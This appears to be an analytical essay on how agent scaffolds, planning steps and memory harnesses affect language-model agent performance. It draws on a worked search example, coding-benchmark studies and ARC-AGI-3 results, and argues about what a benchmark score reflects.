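- *Fixed pipeline.* Engineers choose the stages and their order. In a scaffold called Agentless, the model finds the faulty code, writes a repair and validates it. It does the work within each stage but can't rearrange the stages.
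- *Plan-critique-execute loop.* The scaffold asks the model for a plan, asks it to criticise the plan, has it carry out the steps, and returns to planning when something fails. Alex Turner expected most real-world agency to come from scaffolds like this.
- *Tree search over model outputs.* The scaffold asks for several possible next steps, scores them, often by asking the model again, and continues from the most promising one. If that path fails, it goes back to an earlier one. The model supplies the options, while hand-written code compares them.
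- *Bare loop.* This is the plain scaffold of a simple coding agent, in which the model decides what to do at every step, including whether to write a plan. A scaffold called mini-swe-agent does this in about 100 lines of code.

A scaffold can exclude plans the model might otherwise have tried. For example, a pipeline that only edits program code can't fix a fault in a settings file. A scaffold can also leave every plan available and change only the order in which the system tries them. Or it can add search or checking that the model lacks, such as a program that tests each plan, or a record of dead ends like the files Huang and colleagues gave their models.

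### A search among 4,096 plans

Suppose a task takes six steps with four options at each. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible plans, and only one works. The system tries plans at random without repeating any, and it can detect when one works. An engineer writes a scaffold that sets the option at two of the steps, which leaves 4⁴ = 256 plans.

With 100 tries, free search succeeds 100/4,096 = 2.4 per cent of the time. The scaffold succeeds 100/256 = 39 per cent of the time if the engineer fixed both steps correctly, and never if either is wrong. If *q* is the chance that the scaffold kept the solution and *N* is the number of tries, the chances of success are:

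- free search: *N*/4,096
- scaffold: *q* × *N*/256 up to 256 tries, and *q* after that

| Tries | Free search | Scaffold, *q* = 0.25 | Scaffold, *q* = 0.5 | Scaffold, *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4% | 9.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% |
| 256 | 6.3% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| 1,024 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| 2,048 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| 4,096 | 100% | 25% | 50% | 90% |

Up to 256 tries, the scaffold is ahead whenever *q* is greater than 1/16, the chance that the engineer would get both steps right by guessing. After 256 tries, the scaffold has used up every plan it allows and stops improving, while free search continues to improve. Free search catches up at 4,096 × *q* tries, which is 1,024 tries for *q* = 0.25 and about 3,690 for *q* = 0.9.

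This ceiling disappears if the scaffold tries the engineer's 256 favoured plans first and then moves on to the other 3,840. It does as well as the strict scaffold for the first 256 tries. With *q* = 0.5, it succeeds 73 per cent of the time within 2,048 tries, compared with 50 per cent for both the strict scaffold and free search.

All these figures assume that the system can recognise a working plan. If it couldn't, it would submit one of its 100 plans at random, and free search would have only a 1 in 4,096 chance of success. A reliable checker therefore multiplies the chance of success by 100, while fixing two steps correctly multiplies it by 16. A checker that also identified the earliest wrong step would help far more, because the system could then settle one step at a time. It would need at most 19 tries, with three failures for each of the six steps and then the plan that works.

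Language models do much better than random guessing, so hand-written steps have to be more accurate to help them. Suppose a model chooses the right option at each step with probability 0.8, independently of the other steps. Its first six-step plan works 0.8⁶ = 26 per cent of the time. If the engineer hard-codes two steps correctly, this rises to 0.8⁴ = 41 per cent. But the model would have got both steps right 0.8² = 64 per cent of the time, so the scaffold helps only if the engineer gets both right more often than that. For a model that is right 95 per cent of the time at each step, the threshold rises to 90 per cent, so a scaffold that helps a weak model can make a stronger one less successful.

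### Built-in knowledge and growing computation

Rich Sutton, a reinforcement-learning researcher, described a reversal of this kind in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computation eventually beat systems built on their designers' understanding of a problem. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, building in that understanding helped at first, but progress then levelled off and general methods overtook those systems.

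In the 4,096-plan example, more computation allows more tries. If a system can make 100 tries this year and the number doubles each year, free search overtakes the scaffold with *q* = 0.5 within five years. Guez and colleagues saw a similar reversal on the grid task, where their network, with more training, overtook one with a built-in planning calculation.

However, Sutton recommended search and learning as general methods, so his argument doesn't rule out planners in general. It counts much more against a fixed pipeline, whose stages reflect how people repair software, than against tree search, which can use any amount of extra computation.

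Adding computation alone also works poorly for long tasks. With 20 steps instead of six, there are about a trillion plans, and free search would need more than 30 doublings of computation to overtake the same kind of scaffold. Learning could overtake it much sooner, by making the model so good at choosing steps that the engineer's advice no longer helps. We can't tell from Sutton's historical examples whether this has happened for planning, because it depends on the particular model.

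### Models trained in one scaffold

A scaffold can also affect a model through training. Developers of coding models often train them on records of successful work, and a model trained on records from one scaffold may learn habits that suit only that scaffold. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested this in *DCAS* with a program that passes messages between a scaffold and a model and translates their formats, so they could run the same model in different scaffolds without changing the model or the scaffolds.

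The comparison covers four scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-issue subset of SWE-bench. Most public training records come from OpenHands, which spreads planning through its working loop. Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate planning phase, and mini-swe-agent has none. The table gives the percentage of issues each model solved. Two of the models are base models, and the others are versions of them with further training on coding work.

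| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, from Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA, from Qwen3-32B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1, from Qwen3-32B | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, from Qwen3-30B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

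Thangarajah and colleagues argue that these models learned a scaffold's planning conventions from the further training, such as how finely to divide the work, when to stop exploring and how to respond to a failure. They call this *implicit planning*, as opposed to *explicit planning*, in which the model writes out a plan before acting. Their main evidence is that the base models' scores vary less between scaffolds. Mixing formats in training didn't solve the problem, since Nex-N1 was trained on varied records and still did badly in two of the scaffolds.

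The evidence is weaker than it looks. The base models' scores vary less in percentage points, but they also start much lower. Qwen3-32B's score falls by 72 per cent from OpenHands to mini-swe-agent, a larger proportional drop than for any of the three models trained from it. SWE-Lego did badly in OpenCode because OpenCode couldn't read its command format, which has nothing to do with planning. Outside OpenHands, the trained models still beat their base models in 11 of 12 comparisons, so training tied to one scaffold mostly led to smaller improvements elsewhere, not worse models.

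A second experiment tested explicit planning more directly. The same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, made all the repairs in Claude Code, and the researchers changed only who wrote the plan:

- no plan: 42.8 per cent of issues solved
- a plan by the same model: 48.2 per cent
- a plan by a much larger Qwen model: 49.2 per cent
- a plan by Claude Opus 4.5: 54.2 or 56.0 per cent, depending on a setting
- a plan by Claude Sonnet 4.5: 57.8 per cent

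At its best, the system solved 75 more issues than it did with no plan. Adding a planning step accounts for 27 of them, and having a stronger model write the plan accounts for the other 48. Most of the gain therefore came from the planner's capability, although the scaffold needed a planning step to make use of it.

The planning phase gave the system up to 500 turns to explore the code, in addition to the 100 turns it had for repairs. A strong model may have used those turns to find the bug as well as plan the repair. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to the quality of the plans, but the experiment shows only that the planning phase helped, not how much of the benefit came from planning.

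### Moving the planning step into the model

The researchers then tried to train planning into the model. They collected 576 successful runs in which another model, GLM-4.7, wrote a plan in Claude Code and carried it out. After training on these complete runs, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 52.8 per cent of the issues with no planning step and 55.8 per cent with one. Before training, it had solved 48.2 per cent with a planning step, fewer than it solved without one after training.

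Training only on the planning phases produced a slightly different result. The model solved 53.8 per cent of the issues without a planning step and 53.2 per cent with one. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the model had absorbed the implicit conventions but had never learned to use a written plan. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group trained on successful repairs without plans, so, as they acknowledge, general practice in solving software issues could explain part of the improvement.

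The benefit of training carried over only partly to other scaffolds. Compared with the untrained model working without a plan, the trained model with its own plan gained 13.0 percentage points in Claude Code, the only scaffold used in training, 7.0 in mini-swe-agent and 3.4 in OpenCode. After training, the planning step added 3.0 points in Claude Code, down from 5.4. It added slightly more than before in the other two scaffolds, but a change of one or two points is only five to ten issues and could be chance.

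A strong enough model seems to need little help from its scaffold. Thangarajah and colleagues report that a leading model in mini-swe-agent solves more than 74 per cent of the issues, while Qwen3-32B solves 8 per cent in the same scaffold. This fits Sutton's argument that designers' contributions matter less as general methods improve. But in the experiments, asking an untrained model for a plan never reduced its score. The planning step was unnecessary for some models but did not limit them, perhaps because they were free to write any plan.

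### Checks from outside the model

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who studies automated planning, defends a different kind of scaffold. He argues that language models can't reliably plan by themselves but are good at suggesting plans. In his proposal, the model suggests a plan and a separate program, the validator, checks it against a formal description of the task. The scaffold returns any errors to the model, which tries again. Daneshi, Patra and colleagues describe this in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* as using the validators' feedback to improve the model's output.

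In the 4,096-plan example, this is the checker that reports what went wrong. It doesn't exclude any working plan, as long as its description of the task is correct. In Miró López-Feliu and colleagues' tests, such a checker could have caught the impossible actions that ended most of the agents' attempts at solvable tasks.

The weakness is that somebody has to supply the checker. This is often possible for software, as Bun's test suite shows, but the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had only AI reviewers. An incorrect checker can also do harm by rejecting the one plan that works. More tries won't help then, just as they wouldn't if an engineer had built the wrong step into the scaffold.

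Daneshi and colleagues give the hand-written part more control. They advise against relying on language-model agents for long tasks and want a conventional planning program to decide which agent to call and in what order. In their demonstration, the planner arranges a trip as a sequence of bookings, and a language-model agent makes each one. The planner's description of the world is deliberately simple, so it doesn't need to list every flight. The agent looks up the available flights and chooses one that suits the budget and the rest of the plan.

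After each booking, a monitoring program checks for problems. If the booking failed, the agent tries again. If it succeeded but conflicts with the plan, for instance because the flight arrives too late for the next booking, another agent updates the planner's description. The planner then produces a new plan, so engineers know exactly which part of the system replans.

But the design depends on accurate reports from the agents. If an agent wrongly reports that it booked a hotel, the planner may continue with a plan that no longer works, much as Shakey did when the gremlin moved a block. The planner also can't consider an option that its description leaves out. Daneshi and colleagues suggest that agents could propose additions to the description when they find something important missing, which would let the system change this limit. They show that the design can work but don't measure whether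 it beats a bare loop with the same model.

### Five scaffolds around one model

The best illustration of both sides is a comparison in *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) of five open-source scaffolds on 300 software issues. All five used GPT-4o, now an old model, but differed in their prompts, working procedures and tools. The best scaffold solved 147 issues. Together the five solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five.

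People who think scaffolds limit a model can point to the 37 issues that the best scaffold missed and another solved, since the model was evidently able to solve them. Each of the other four scaffolds missed between 65 and 82 of the 184. People who think scaffolds help can point to the same 37 issues, since the model solved them only in a different scaffold. Each design seems to have made some issues easier to solve and others harder, so the comparison can't support a general verdict for or against scaffolds.

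Some of the difference may also be due to chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a scaffold has an even chance of solving each of 100 issues. One run would solve about 50, but five runs would together solve about 97. Hao and colleagues don't report repeated runs of any one scaffold in this comparison, so it is unclear how many of the 37 issues needed a different design and how many needed only another try.

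Running all five scaffolds also wouldn't be enough to reach the total of 184, because they would produce up to five different repairs for each issue and someone would have to identify the right one. Here, too, much of the benefit of extra search depends on having a reliable check.

Hao and colleagues use the comparison to argue that people shouldn't have to write scaffolds by hand. In their system, Claude Opus 4.5 reads the records of another model's attempts, works out why they succeeded or failed, and edits the scaffold. In one software repair example, agents often saved their changes in a way that left the evaluator with an empty repair. Adding a check before submission raised the success rate by more than 2 per cent. The check kept the model from losing finished work without changing how it planned.

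When GPT-5 mini performed the tasks, the revised scaffolds averaged 66.2 per cent across 13 task sets, compared with 60.1 per cent for the best hand-designed scaffold. But when GPT-5 mini also revised the scaffolds, they scored lower than the hand-designed ones in most subjects. The advantage therefore depended on knowledge from a stronger model, as it did with the borrowed plans in Claude Code.

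Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a scaffold that the working model revises by itself. The model can save memories, write reusable skills and change its own prompt during a task, and it began two Pokémon games with no hand-made tools. A scaffold therefore need not be hand-written, and Sutton's argument applies mainly to hand-written parts.

### A benchmark of unfamiliar games

The largest reported effects of scaffolds come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, explains that players receive no instructions and must discover both the rules and the aim. Each game is a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares that changes only when the player acts. To succeed, the player must therefore explore, build a world model, choose a goal and plan how to reach it.

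The benchmark scores each completed level by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the system's number and squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25 per cent for that level. A low score can therefore mean that a system failed to finish levels, wasted actions, or both.

Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds using three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on the full public set. In a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent without a scaffold and 97.1 per cent with one. In another game, it scored 0.0 per cent both times. So a hand-written strategy can make an enormous difference, but only where it suits the problem. The second result doesn't show that the scaffold kept the model from finding a solution, since the model also scored zero without it.

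The foundation decided not to use specially designed scaffolds for its official results, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not its engineers'. To show that engineering can produce a high score without an intelligent model, the foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying human moves.

### Planning or memory?

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported Astra's results on games that are not public. Its best score was 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness. Neither harness supplied a planning procedure or a strategy for the games.

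The two harnesses differed in what the model could retain. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The table compares the scores at each reasoning setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
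|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Better memory also reduced token use and running time. Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort setting with both harnesses, across the public and private games. In these cases, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and were about 3.7 times as fast.

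OpenAI had already proposed an explanation for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

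OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, since it makes the company's model look better and gives people a reason to use one of its products. However, the Astra results from the foundation that runs the benchmark also support the explanation.

The gain is therefore best described as a gain in memory, but memory and planning are hard to separate in a long game. The Standard harness discards, among other things, plans the model has already made. A model that loses its plan after each move must either remake it or act without it, so the plan can't be a commitment in Bratman's sense, however good the model is at planning. The Provider Adapter doesn't plan for the model, but it may preserve the model's plans between moves.

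Astra could preserve some plans even with the Standard harness by writing them in its notes. It developed a compact notation for the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it intended to make next. One note listed, in order, three changes to make to parts of a mechanism. The foundation's analysis also found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into symbolic world models. Astra could evidently plan in this harness, but its notes may have left out things it later needed.

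The results don't show which kind of memory mattered most. The Provider Adapter both preserved reasoning and used compaction, and people outside OpenAI can't read the preserved reasoning. Astra also scored 96.7 per cent with its reasoning effort set to none, when there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, so keeping the rest of the history may account for much of the gain. To separate the effect of remembered plans from that of other memories, researchers could delete a model's intended moves but keep the rules it has discovered, and then do the reverse.

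The foundation also tried Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat, a third to predict the guards' patrols, and a fourth to compare those predictions with what happened. The scaffold's engineers had provided a place to run code, and Astra used it to build a planner for the game. The planner was a separate component that people could read, but nobody had written it in advance. This is a small, practical example of Veedrac's point that a system which writes text can produce an agent as its answer.

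Some planning methods that begin in scaffolds later become part of models. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to reason in steps before answering. OpenAI later built this kind of reasoning into its o1 model. The foundation expects the most general ideas from scaffold research to follow the same path. Thangarajah and colleagues tried to achieve a similar shift by training on plans. Whether a planning ability belongs to the scaffold or the model may therefore change over time.

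### What a score belongs to

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that a score means little until it's clear what was compared. Suppose two models score 62 and 58. If both worked in the same scaffold, the difference is evidence about the models in that scaffold. If each had a scaffold designed for it, the difference is between two complete systems, and the better model might be in the worse system. Both comparisons are useful. Zhu and colleagues liken the first to testing engines on a bench and the second to timing whole cars around a track, where the faster car doesn't necessarily have the better engine.

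They therefore hold that models should be compared using the same planning scaffold and the same way of managing memory. By this standard, some early coverage of Astra was misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The older model's figure came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. That is still a very large improvement, and the only one that can be credited to the change of model. ARC Prize now publishes results from the two harnesses separately.

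Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports a score of 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 using the Strands scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent. If the result holds on games the scaffold's designers had never seen, it would show that a good scaffold can make up most of the difference between two models. It would be much weaker evidence of this if the games were public, because the designers could have studied them beforehand.

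Using the same scaffold for every model doesn't make a comparison neutral. OpenAI trained its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards it may put them at a disadvantage against models trained differently. The ranking of the coding models that Thangarajah and colleagues tested also changes with the scaffold. SERA beats SWE-Lego in OpenHands, by 54.2 per cent to 52.6, but loses to it in Claude Code, by 33.4 to 44.2. Zhu and colleagues accept that a controlled comparison holds only for the conditions it was run under, and they treat its stability under other conditions as something to measure separately.

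To isolate the effect of a hand-written planning step, researchers would have to add and remove only that step while keeping memory, tools and total computation the same. They would also need to repeat the test with weak and strong models and with different numbers of tries, because the 4,096-plan example suggests that the answer can reverse as model strength or the number of tries increases. The plan-source experiment comes closest to this design, but it used a single model for the repairs and gave the planned runs extra time to explore.
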